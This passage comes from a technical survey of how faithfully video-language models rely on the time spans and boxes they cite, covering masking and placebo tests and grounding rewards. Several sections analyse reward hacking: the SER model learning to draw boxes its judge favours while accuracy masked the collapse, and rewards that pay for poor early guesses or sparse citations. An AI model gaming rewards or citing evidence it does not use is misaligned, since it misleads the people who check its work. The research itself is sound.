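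Correcting the cited times raised Video-Thinker's accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on 128 questions, or about two more correct answers. The gain was 22.6 points, or about 29 more correct answers, for a model trained to rely on the cited times, and 5.6 points for a comparison model trained by reinforcement learning alone. The model trained for reliance outputs only a time span and an answer, so the corrected times come immediately before the answer. Video-Thinker writes descriptions and analysis in between, which gives it more opportunity to return to its original conclusion.

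For models that crop the video and watch the segment again, the experimenters instead made the correction by replacing the cropped segment itself, so the model received a close-up of the evidence. Video-o3 still gained only 3.4 points, while a similar agent trained for reliance gained 21.4. This is surprising because Video-o3 did best of the ten on ReGAP. It may take its answers from its first look at the whole video and then crop the part it has already used. In that case, deleting that part would hurt its performance, but a better crop would not help much.

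### When the answer is itself a time span

*Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler task, in which the model receives a description, such as "another person is fixing a doorknob", and returns the span of video in which it happens. A model can return a correct span without finding the event, either by answering without using the video or by learning the annotators' habits. With every frame blacked out, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gives a span for 12% of the questions in Charades-STA, a standard test of this task, and for 78% after fine-tuning on 2,400 labeled examples. Always answering "0 to 10 seconds" is correct for 31.7% of the questions at a threshold of 0.5, which is two thirds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate.

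#### The masking test with a placebo

The test keeps the answer fixed and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The experimenters calculate the answer's log-likelihood, averaged over its tokens, on three versions of the video: the original, one with the frames inside the annotated span blacked out (13.2–23.7 s in the doorknob video), and one with an equal number of frames blacked out elsewhere. The last version is the placebo, and they draw its blacked-out frames three times and average the results.

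evidence drop = log-likelihood on the original − log-likelihood with the event masked

placebo drop = log-likelihood on the original − log-likelihood with other frames masked

ψ = evidence drop − placebo drop

A model that reacts equally to all missing frames has a ψ of 0, however strongly it reacts. To measure the effect of training, Jin and colleagues calculate Γ, the average change in ψ from the original model to the trained one, on questions that both models localize correctly. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce a Γ with a margin of error as large as 0.23, so the researchers ignore any smaller Γ.

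The table shows changes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has a hit rate of 48.0% and a ψ of about 0.2. The fourth column gives the change, for newly generated answers, in the share of correct answers that a model loses when the event is masked, relative to the placebo. For the last column, the experimenters moved the event to another place in the video and checked how often the model's answer moved with it.

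| Model | Hits at 0.5 (points) | Γ | Correct answers lost to masking (points) | Answer follows moved event (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on labeled spans | +9.4 | −0.09 | −14.7 | +7.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on tIoU | +13.6 | 0.00 | −6.1 | +8.7 |
| TimeZero | +19.8 | −0.08 | +1.3 | +16.2 |
| Time-R1 | +12.2 | +0.02 | −4.4 | +15.3 |
| VideoChat-R1 | +20.1 | +0.05 | +8.2 | +20.8 |
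| Placebo-controlled training | +4.4 | +1.63 | +15.7 | +6.1 |

The first five models became more accurate, but their answers depend on the event no more than before. Part of the improvement is real, since three of them follow a moved event much more often. Part of it comes from answering without visual evidence. TimeZero gives a span for 97% of all-black videos when tested with Time-R1's prompt. Part comes from matching one set of labels. On 870 questions with both the original labels and the stricter ones from *TimeLens*, the three public models lead Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 9 to 19 points under the original labels but are roughly level with it under the new ones. Conversely, a model trained on *TimeLens* data had a hit rate of 41.7% on the original labels, which rose to 67.8% when all its spans were set to eight seconds around the same centers.

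These models still use the event even though Γ is near zero. Their accuracy rose without any increase in how much they depend on it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they were trained from, already loses 69% of its correct answers when the event is masked, relative to the placebo. The newly correct answers also need the video. For the model trained by reinforcement learning, 24% of them stayed correct when the event was masked, compared with 88% under the placebo.

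#### Training against the placebo

Because ψ comes from the model's own likelihoods, a developer can train on it directly. Let r be the logarithm of the ratio of the annotated answer's likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the original model. The loss for each edited video has three parts, where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) and β is a scaling constant.

- **Evidence:** softplus(−β[r(original) − r(event masked)]) rewards the model for finding the answer less likely without the event.
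- **Contrast:** softplus(−β[r(placebo) − r(event masked)]) rewards it for losing more from the event than from other frames.
- **Limit:** max(0, placebo drop − 1.25 × original model's placebo drop − 0.10) penalizes it for reacting to the placebo.

The full loss adds an ordinary training loss on the labeled spans, weighted by α. The edits used in training also include swapping, pixelating and reordering frames.

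All three parts were necessary. With the evidence term alone, the model learned to react to any missing frames. Its evidence drop rose to 2.44, but its placebo drop also rose to 1.65, and Γ was 0.54. Adding the contrast term increased Γ to 2.05 and reduced the placebo drop to 0.49. Adding the limit then reduced the placebo drop to 0.01, but it also lowered Γ to 1.63.

Γ rose by similar amounts in all five models that Jin and colleagues trained this way, but the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.7 points for VideoChat-R1 to a gain of 20.9 for TimeLens. Within each model, accuracy also trades off against Γ. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raising α from 0.25 to 1 increased the accuracy gain from 2.1 to 6.7 points but cut Γ from 2.03 to 1.03. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised accuracy by 9.4 points. On a second dataset, QVHighlights, the method left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy unchanged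 at α = 0.5, whereas ordinary fine-tuning added 6.8 points. The best compromise was to add the new loss, with a small weight, to reinforcement learning on tIoU, which kept the accuracy gain on Charades-STA and raised Γ to about 0.9.

The scores make what Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned look broader than it is. Almost all of the added dependence is in the tokens that open and close the answer, and very little is in the times (0.07). When the event is no longer in the video, the model usually declines to give a span. This helps someone check its citations, but it is a different skill from using the frames to place the span's boundaries.

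### Unusual videos and artificial clips

Videos with missing or black frames look unnatural, so a model might lose confidence in its answer even if it never used the deleted part. Random deletions address most of this problem, since they look equally strange. In ReliaNeedle, they changed accuracy by no more than 2.4 points for the models with published figures. Black patches are more disruptive. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, patches at control positions covering 8.7% of the picture area changed 5.5% of correct answers on everyday videos.

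Random frames are still an imperfect control because they often show nothing of interest. A model that reacts to the loss of any event, relevant or not, would appear to rely on the right one. Jin and colleagues address this problem best. They took videos with two annotated events, A and B, and always scored the span of A. When the description named A, masking A hurt the score more than masking B. They then changed only the description, so that it named B. In ten of eleven of their trained models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TimeZero or Time-R1, the effect of training reversed, and masking B hurt the score more. A general reaction to missing events can't explain this reversal. In the versions of VideoChat-R1, the effect shrank but didn't reverse.

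The objection to ReliaNeedle, that its videos are unlike ordinary ones, is more serious. An inserted clip begins and ends with a cut between unrelated footage, and it is the only part of the video that bears on the question. Ordinary videos are full of repetition, and scores on them are much lower. On Video-Oasis, a collection of questions from 14 existing benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a ReGAP of 0.09, compared with 0.60 on ReliaNeedle. The order of the models can change too. LOVE-R1 scores below its backbone on ReliaNeedle, but on Video-Oasis its ReGAP is 0.36, four times the backbone's. So the result that nine of ten models rely on their spans less than their backbone does may not hold for ordinary videos.

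A low score is also hard to interpret when the cited person or object appears in many frames. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* blacked out the boxes that small models had cited, and compared this with blacking out boxes of the same size elsewhere on the same frames. In simple computer-generated scenes, blacking out the cited boxes changed 9.7% of correct answers, compared with 4.5% for the other boxes. In everyday videos, the figures were 2.3% and 2.1%, but the models had cited a person or object on only about two of 16 frames, and it was visible on 14. Blacking it out everywhere changed 10.2% of correct answers, compared with 5.5% for the control. The answers in these videos therefore depended on the person or object the models cited, but not on the particular moment.

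### Models that do not reveal their confidence

ReGAP and Γ both need the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, which many commercial models don't provide. Counting changed answers is the natural substitute, but it requires care because some models give different answers when asked the same question again.

AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, tested an agent that answers questions about a long video by searching it and retrieving frames. For 1,258 questions, they repeatedly scrambled the retrieved frames so that their content was unrecognizable, and recorded how often the answer changed. It changed 63.9% of the time with scrambled frames, but also 34.6% of the time when they reran the same steps with the frames intact, so scrambling accounts for only 29.3 percentage points.

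The average score was stable across three separate experiments, but scores for individual questions were not. With three runs of each kind, a score can take only seven values, and 31% of the questions scored zero. The standard error for one question is √([d(1 − d) + s(1 − s)] / k), where d and s are the rates at which the answer changes with scrambled and intact frames, and k is the number of runs of each kind. At the average rates, three runs give a standard error of 0.39, which is larger than the average effect, and ten runs reduce it to 0.21. This method can therefore measure how much a closed model depends on its evidence overall, but testing an individual answer reliably would take an impractical number of runs.

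Rerunning the model on the intact video measures how much its answers vary by chance. A placebo is still needed to test whether scrambling other frames would affect the answers as much.

### One span per answer

These tests give one result per answer, even when a model cites several moments. Shu and colleagues reduce each single-pass response to one span, using a rule that depends on the model's format. For Video-Thinker, they take the first cited interval, so the test would wrongly show no reliance if the evidence the model used was in the second. For VisionCoach and Open-o3-Video, which cite single timestamps, they take ten seconds on either side of the first one. For the backbones, they take everything from the earliest start to the latest end. For models that crop the video over several turns, they delete all the requested segments together.

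*Does the Model Use What It Cites?* comes closer to testing a chain, because its models give a span and a box for every step. But it blacks out all the cited boxes at once, so the result doesn't show which step mattered.

### A proposal for testing each step

A natural extension, not tested in the works above, would be to delete the cited span of one step at a time. *ICE (2026)* offers a partial model in preliminary work on written reasoning. It removes single steps or keeps only some of them, asks for a new answer, and compares the results with those from randomly chosen steps.

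Testing each step with its own question is better than measuring only the final answer, because a model can often answer correctly without seeing the moment a step cites. In the passport chain, the woman packs the passport at 20–30 s, but a viewer who sees only the boy put it in the drawer can still answer correctly. Deleting the packing should therefore leave the final answer unchanged, even if the model based its first step on that moment. The question for that step could be "Where does the woman put the passport?" For each step, the experimenter would give the model the true results of the earlier steps, as in error-isolated evaluation, and measure its confidence in the step's statement with and without the cited span. The model must write the step again after each deletion, because otherwise it could copy the result from its earlier text.

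One moment in a video can also reveal what happened in another. When the boy takes the passport out of the rucksack at 70–76 s, he shows where the woman had put it. The experimenter would therefore have to delete spans in groups as well as one at a time. For example, a model might cite both the boy's action and the open drawer at 100–110 s, and give the answer "the drawer" a probability of 0.90 on the full video.

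| Deleted footage | Probability of "the drawer" | ReGAP |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 0.89 | – |
| Boy's action only | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Open drawer only | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.35 | 1.23 |

Neither moment seems to matter when tested alone, but the answer depends on the two together. The table uses the same random result throughout for simplicity, but in practice the random blocks should match the length of each deletion and avoid every cited span. Research on written reasoning suggests that such cases may be common. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, which is one reason its experiments use groups of steps.

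Testing every group of steps is practical only for short chains. Each group takes four runs, one for the deletion and three for the random blocks, so a three-step chain with seven possible groups takes 29 runs, including one on the full video. An eight-step chain has 255 groups and would take 1,021 runs. For long chains, it would be better to test each step alone, all steps together, and a random sample of the other groups. Steps that are pure inferences have no moment to delete and would need a different test, such as changing the earlier results they build on.

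## Training models to cite the right moments

Developers can use the same measurements in training by rewarding a model when the times it cites match a reference. As the ReGAP results showed, a model trained this way may locate the evidence more often but depend on it less, so the details of the reward and the training data matter.

### How a reward shapes the cited times

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model responds to a training question, and a program scores the response by a fixed rule, such as whether the chosen option is correct. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question, often four to sixteen, and the program compares each response's score with the scores of the rest of the group.

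advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every response in the group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

Suppose a model writes four responses to the passport question, and the reference span is 70–76 s. The table shows each response's advantage under three rewards that Shu and colleagues compare. The first gives 1 for a correct answer, the second adds half the tIoU to that, and the third gives only half the tIoU. All three also give 0.1 for the right format.

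| Response | Answer only | Answer and overlap | Overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drawer", 70–76 s | +1.00 | +1.34 | +1.00 |
| "The drawer", 20–30 s | +1.00 | +0.45 | −1.00 |
| "The rucksack", 70–76 s | −1.00 | −0.45 | +1.00 |
| "The rucksack", 20–30 s | −1.00 | −1.34 | −1.00 |

Rewarding only the answer does not constrain the cited time. The first two responses have the same advantage, so training reinforces whatever time accompanied the correct answer. Adding the overlap to the reward gives them different advantages, but the second response still scores above the group's average, so training still reinforces answering correctly while citing the wrong moment. Only the third reward discourages that response, but it also favors a wrong answer with a good citation.

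### What the different rewards check

#### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

MUSEG, a method for training models to locate events, rewards a model for repeating times from its reasoning in its answer. This discourages it from reasoning about 20–30 s and then answering 70–76 s. But the reward only checks that the times agree, so a model that wrote 20–30 s in both places would satisfy it while being wrong about the boy's action. Copying a time is also much easier than finding an event. The reward therefore needs to be paired with one that compares the times with a reference.

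#### Repeated guesses at one event

In *TAR*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2025) make that comparison inside the reasoning. To locate a described event, their model writes a series of guesses, each in a special tag, and gives the last one as its answer. Because all the guesses are about the same event, they are repeated attempts at one citation, not evidence for separate steps.

Ordinary tIoU is 0 for every span that misses the reference, whether by a second or by a minute. Guo and colleagues replace it with a soft overlap that can be negative.

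soft overlap = (earlier end − later start) / (later end − earlier start)

For the boy's action at 70–76 s, a guess of 80–90 s scores −0.2 and a guess of 100–110 s scores −0.6, so the model gets some credit for moving closer. The reward for the series of guesses has three terms:

- the sum of the soft overlaps, with the first guess multiplied by 1, the second by 2 and so on
- plus 1 for each guess that is better than the one before it, and minus 1 for each that isn't
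- minus 5 times the square of the difference between the number of guesses and a target number

The last term keeps the model from earning more reward just by making more guesses. Without it, three guesses, each with a soft overlap of 0.5, would earn 3 points from the first term, and ten equally good guesses would earn 27.5. The ablation on Charades-STA shows how much this matters.

| Terms in the reward | Mean tIoU (%) | Hits at 0.7 (%) |
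|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 39.1 | 31.2 |
| Overlap and improvement | 41.1 | 32.4 |
| Overlap and number of guesses | 58.5 | 47.9 |
| All three | 61.1 | 50.2 |

Guo and colleagues explain that the model may write too many guesses without the limit. They kept the overlap term in every version because the model may otherwise start with a very wide span and narrow it only slightly each time.

Rewarding guesses helps less than the rise from 39.1% to 61.1% suggests, because most of that rise reverses a drop caused by the unlimited reward. Guo and colleagues also trained a model on the same data with an ordinary tIoU reward for the final span alone, and it reached 59.8%, so rewarding guesses added 1.3 points. That gain also depends on a first round of supervised training, in which the model imitates 30,000 good examples filtered from its own earlier output. Without that round, the score was 59.3%.

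A model that can locate the event immediately still scores higher if it writes two poor guesses first. Giving the exact span three times earns 6 points for overlap and loses 2 for not improving, a total of 4. Giving guesses with overlaps of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 earns 4.1 points for overlap and 2 for improving, a total of 6.1. Guo and colleagues report that the guesses improved on 92.1% of test samples, but this could reflect either a real search or poor guesses written first to raise the score.

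#### The best match for each clue

*TimeThink* rewards each step of a reasoning chain with the highest tIoU between the step's cited span and any of the question's reference spans. It also assigns credit more precisely than ordinary GRPO. Words in the final answer receive the advantage of the whole response, while words in a reasoning step receive that advantage plus half of the step's own. A badly cited step with an advantage of −1, in a good response with an advantage of +1, still gets +0.5, so training reinforces it, though less than a well-cited step.

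In the ablation, adding this reward to the usual rewards for answer and format raised mean tIoU on Charades-STA from 49.3% to 54.3%. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks rose by 0.5, 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points.

Two other ways of scoring the steps did less well. A reward of 1 or 0, depending on whether the tIoU reaches a threshold, gave 51.1%, and the average tIoU with all the reference spans gave 52.9%. *TimeThink* describes both as vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. The paper's reason for the threshold is that the model gets no credit for small improvements, but that is a weak signal, not really a loophole. The average does have a loophole, because if the evidence is four consecutive shots of equal length, a span that covers all four scores 0.25, the same as a span that matches one of them exactly. Taking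 the best match gives 0.25 to the first span and 1 to the second.

As the swapped plant chain showed, though, the best match can't tell whether a step cites its own moment or another step's.

The reference spans are also rough. Software cut each video at its shot changes, and Qwen3-VL-235B rated how relevant each piece was to the question and answer. In one printed example, a vacuum cleaner advertisement shows the caption "The wand and hose extend to 4.4 metres", and the reference for a question about that caption is 28–40 s. Another question asks what feature lets the cleaner reach stairs and high places. The caption gives the answer, but the reference is 40–49 s, so a model that cited the caption would get no credit.

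#### Annotated times and boxes

*Open-o3-Video* rewards timestamps and object boxes in the model's reasoning. When the annotation is a span, the time reward is the share of the model's timestamps that fall inside it. When the annotation is a set of single moments, the reward decreases along a bell curve as the distance to the nearest moment grows. The curve narrows during training, so a three-second error gets a reward of 0.75 at first and 0.01 later. A box gets credit only if its timestamp is within three seconds of an annotated moment, so the model isn't rewarded for finding the right object at the wrong time.

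In the ablation, the full method had a combined V-STaR score of 46.6, compared with 45.2 without the narrowing curve and 44.9 without the time condition on boxes. These drops of 1.4 and 1.7 are not much larger than the 0.8 difference between two published test results for the finished model. Removing all timed evidence from training lowered the score to 41.0, but that version also lacked the timed examples used in supervised training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

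A model could exploit this reward by citing fewer timestamps, because one safe timestamp inside the span earns the full time reward and there is no penalty for leaving out the rest of the evidence. On a sample of 150 questions, the trained model cited an average of 1.37 timestamps per response. It may have learned to exploit the reward, or most questions in the sample may depend on only one moment.

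The training input may also reveal some of the answers. The model receives 16 evenly spaced frames, each labeled with its time, plus any annotated key frames. A frame that breaks the even spacing is therefore likely to be evidence, and the model could learn to cite it for that reason. This can't have inflated the V-STaR scores, because the test videos contain only evenly spaced frames, but it may have made the training less effective.

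#### A judge for each claim

*SER* uses a judge model, InternVL3-8B, to grade each of the video model's claims instead of comparing them with annotated evidence. Each claim consists of an object, a box and a timestamp. The judge receives the frame nearest to the timestamp with the box drawn on it, a close-up of the boxed area, the question and the correct answer. It grades how relevant the content is and how well the box fits, and *SER* multiplies the two grades. The video model can therefore earn credit for good evidence that an annotator overlooked.

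The reward also includes a time penalty, which measures the distance from the cited time to the nearest frame the model received, not to the true moment. The model can therefore avoid the penalty completely by copying the time of any frame. Checking whether the moment is right depends on how the judge interprets a single frame, which cannot show that something moved. If the model claimed that the boy moved the passport at 5 s, and the frame showed a closed drawer, a judge that knows the answer is "the drawer" might well find the frame relevant.

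The ablation is consistent with the judge checking places better than times. Adding the judge to the answer and format rewards raised the mean overlap of the boxes from 12.4% to 30.7% in the what-when-where sequence, but raised mean tIoU only from 26.3% to 27.9% and accuracy from 60.0% to 61.6%. The method also still uses time labels. In about 27,000 of its 56,000 training samples, the task is to locate an event in time, and the answer reward is the tIoU with an annotated span.

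*SER* also reports a clear case of reward hacking. Doubling the weight of the judge's score, with the other weights unchanged, cut the overlap of the boxes from 18.5% to 0.5%. The model had apparently learned to draw boxes that the judge scored highly. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 59.1% to 59.7%, so anyone checking only the answers would have missed the problem. Doubling the weight of the answer instead raised the overlap to 30.7%, which is the published result.

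The judge's scores still agreed fairly well with people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.71 between its scores and the average rating from three people on 750 claims. The correlation between the people's ratings and overlap with the annotated box was only 0.17, which supports the argument that one annotation is a poor guide to what counts as evidence. But a judge that agrees with people on ordinary claims can still misjudge claims from a model that has learned to get high scores from it.

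#### Visual prompts during training

VisionCoach changes the input as well as the reward, by adding visual prompts to the videos during training. The model may learn to follow these prompts, which ordinary videos don't have, so only tests without them are informative. In one such test, by Shu and colleagues on ReliaNeedle, VisionCoach located the evidence more often than its backbone but relied on that evidence less.

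### Training data in which the answer needs the span

All rewards that use reference spans assume that the spans contain the evidence. Shu and colleagues also ran their deletion test on training data. On two of these sets, Video-Thinker-10K and Seeker-173K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still gave 82% and 84% of its correct answers without the annotated spans. Developers also train models on NExT-GQA and CG-Bench, where the spans mattered even less. With such data, a model can learn to output the annotated span and to answer the question as two unrelated tasks.

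To test whether better data would help, they ran 20,000 ordinary samples from these sets through the filter described earlier, in which two judge models check whether the annotated span is sufficient and necessary for the answer. Only about 2,000 passed.

They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different selections. The training was supervised, with no reward, and taught the model to reproduce the annotated span and the answer. The last column covers the more ordinary videos of Video-Oasis.

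| Training data | Correct answers, ReliaNeedle (%) | Hits at 0.3, ReliaNeedle (%) | ReGAP, ReliaNeedle | ReGAP, Video-Oasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backbone) | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 ordinary samples | 58.2 | 61.3 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 2,000 of these at random | 57.0 | 46.6 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| The 2,000 that passed | 57.2 | 46.8 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 20,000 new samples, unfiltered | 57.9 | 60.0 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
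| 20,000 new samples that passed (EviCe) | 59.4 | 68.1 | 1.07 | 0.41 |

Training on the ordinary samples made the model find the evidence more often but depend on it less. The random selection of 2,000 also lowered ReGAP, so training on less data doesn't by itself explain the improvement from the filtered samples. But 2,000 samples were too few to improve the hit rate. The larger EviCe set raised both the hit rate and ReGAP.

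Shu and colleagues built EviCe with an automatic pipeline, RelyGen, mostly from question sets without time labels. A language model first removes questions it can answer without the video, then turns each remaining question and answer into a description of the event to look for. Software splits the video into 30-second clips and captions them, and a model picks up to three clips whose captions match the description. Two different models then locate the event in each clip. If their spans have a tIoU above 0.7, the pipeline keeps the part they share. Finally, the two judges apply the filter. On the finished data, deleting the spans left Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 13.6% of its correct answers, compared with 94.9% after random deletions.

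EviCe also helped models that other teams had already trained to cite moments. VideoChat-R1.5's ReGAP on ReliaNeedle rose from 0.44 to 0.99 and its hit rate from 47.1% to 68.9%. LOVE-R1's ReGAP rose from 0.49 to 1.20. Unfiltered samples from the same pipeline raised both models' hit rates but lowered their ReGAP, and also lowered each model's accuracy by several points.

The filter and the test may favor each other, because both ReliaNeedle and EviCe consist of questions whose evidence appears in only one place. The improvement on Video-Oasis, which uses ordinary videos, answers much of this concern. ReGAP more than quadrupled there, though it remained well below its level on ReliaNeedle. The filter must also discard many reasonable questions, such as those about a goal that the broadcast replays.

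### Rewarding the answer or the overlap

Shu and colleagues compared the three rewards from the passport example by running GRPO on EviCe questions. They ran it both on the backbone and on a model that had already had supervised training on a third of EviCe. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Start | Reward | Correct, ReliaNeedle (%) | ReGAP, ReliaNeedle | Correct, Video-Oasis (%) | ReGAP, Video-Oasis |
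|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | No GRPO | 57.2 | 0.60 | 29.8 | 0.09 |
| Backbone | Answer | 64.1 | 0.17 | 32.6 | 0.05 |
| Backbone | Answer and overlap | 62.9 | 0.70 | 32.5 | 0.16 |
| Backbone | Overlap | 64.0 | 0.54 | 30.6 | 0.15 |
| Supervised | No GRPO | 57.2 | 1.07 | 33.0 | 0.35 |
| Supervised | Answer | 61.2 | 0.86 | 34.8 | 0.28 |
| Supervised | Answer and overlap | 61.5 | 0.96 | 34.9 | 0.31 |
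| Supervised | Overlap | 60.8 | 1.15 | 34.7 | 0.44 |

After supervised training, the three rewards led to almost the same accuracy, but the overlap reward increased reliance while the other two reduced it. Shu and colleagues explain this with the case in the second row of the passport table, where a response with the right answer and the wrong moment still earns a good reward. The overlap reward improved accuracy nearly as much as the others, even though it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. This makes sense if the model's answers already depend on the span it cites, because a better span then leads to a better answer.

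A further experiment supports this explanation. It added up to 10,000 samples whose only question was when a described event happens, and rewarded only the overlap. For the model with supervised training, accuracy on Video-Oasis rose from 34.7% to 36.8%, and ReGAP stayed at about 0.45. For the model without supervised training, accuracy did not improve and ReGAP fell from 0.15 to 0.11. Practice at finding moments improved question answering only when the model had already learned to use the moments it found.

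The results vary somewhat between models. Qwen3-VL-8B followed the same pattern, with ReGAP on ReliaNeedle rising from 1.15 to 1.23 under the overlap reward and falling under the other two. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from another model family, started at 1.33 and fell to 1.09 with the overlap reward and 0.80 with the answer reward. On Video-Oasis, its ReGAP held at about 0.71 with the overlap reward and dropped to 0.32 with the answer reward. Results across the three models are therefore good evidence that rewarding answers after supervised training reduces reliance, but it is less certain that rewarding overlap increases it.

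Shu and colleagues' tables do not fully support their conclusion that rewarding only grounding gives the best accuracy as well as the best ReGAP. That method did not have the highest accuracy on either benchmark for any of the three models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the most accurate version on Video-Oasis was the backbone trained on answers alone, with an accuracy of 37.1% and a ReGAP of 0.21, compared with 36.1% and 0.67 for the recommended method. A developer who wants citations that people can check may gladly give up one point of accuracy for the higher ReGAP.

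ReGAP may also exaggerate the difference between the rewards. It divides by the model's typical confidence, and rewarding correct answers could make a model more confident without changing how often it needs the span. The flip gap would show whether this happened, but Shu and colleagues report it only for the ten existing models. Their experiment with corrected times confirms the benefit of supervised training on EviCe, since the model with that training gained far more from the correction than the one without, but it does not compare the rewards used after that training.

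These models also write no reasoning. In the single-pass format, a response earns a reward only if it contains nothing but time spans in place of the reasoning, followed by the answer. If there are several spans, the program pools them before calculating the overlap, so the reward doesn't reflect which span supports which step. About 31% of the EviCe samples have more than one piece of evidence, so they would be a natural starting point for a reward that scores each step separately.

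### Combined rewards and the missing test

*TimeThink*, *Open-o3-Video* and *SER* all report that rewarding evidence together with answers improves both. Shu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the combined reward also raised accuracy from either starting point. When training began from the backbone, it also raised reliance, from 0.60 to 0.70 on ReliaNeedle. A combined reward seems to help a model that depends little on its citations but hurt one that already depends on them heavily.

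Most of these papers don't test whether the answer depends on the cited moment. Guo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B rate how faithful the reasoning is, but the text of a chain doesn't show which frames produced the answer. *SER* and *TimeThink* report accuracy and overlap. *TimeThink* also ends with a long second stage that drops the reward for clues and relies mainly on rewards for the final output, including answers. Mean tIoU rose from 52.4% to 54.3% during that stage, but hit rates also rose for many models whose reliance fell.

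*Open-o3-Video* includes a small deletion test on 150 questions. Removing the two frames nearest to each cited timestamp lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 66.0%, or four fewer correct answers, while removing as many random frames lowered it to 68.0%, or one fewer. This suggests that the model relied more on the cited frames, but a difference of three questions is too small to establish much, and the remaining frames may have shown the same evidence. On ReliaNeedle, where other frames could not show the same evidence, the model's ReGAP was less than half of its backbone's.

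Open-o3-Video and VisionCoach scored below their backbone, while Shu and colleagues' model, trained from the same backbone with a combined reward, scored above it. The most likely reason is the training data, since that model learned from questions that require the cited span. But the models also differ in their prompts, rewards and earlier training. Shu and colleagues ran GRPO only on filtered data, so running it with the same reward on the unfiltered samples would show how much of the difference comes from the filter.
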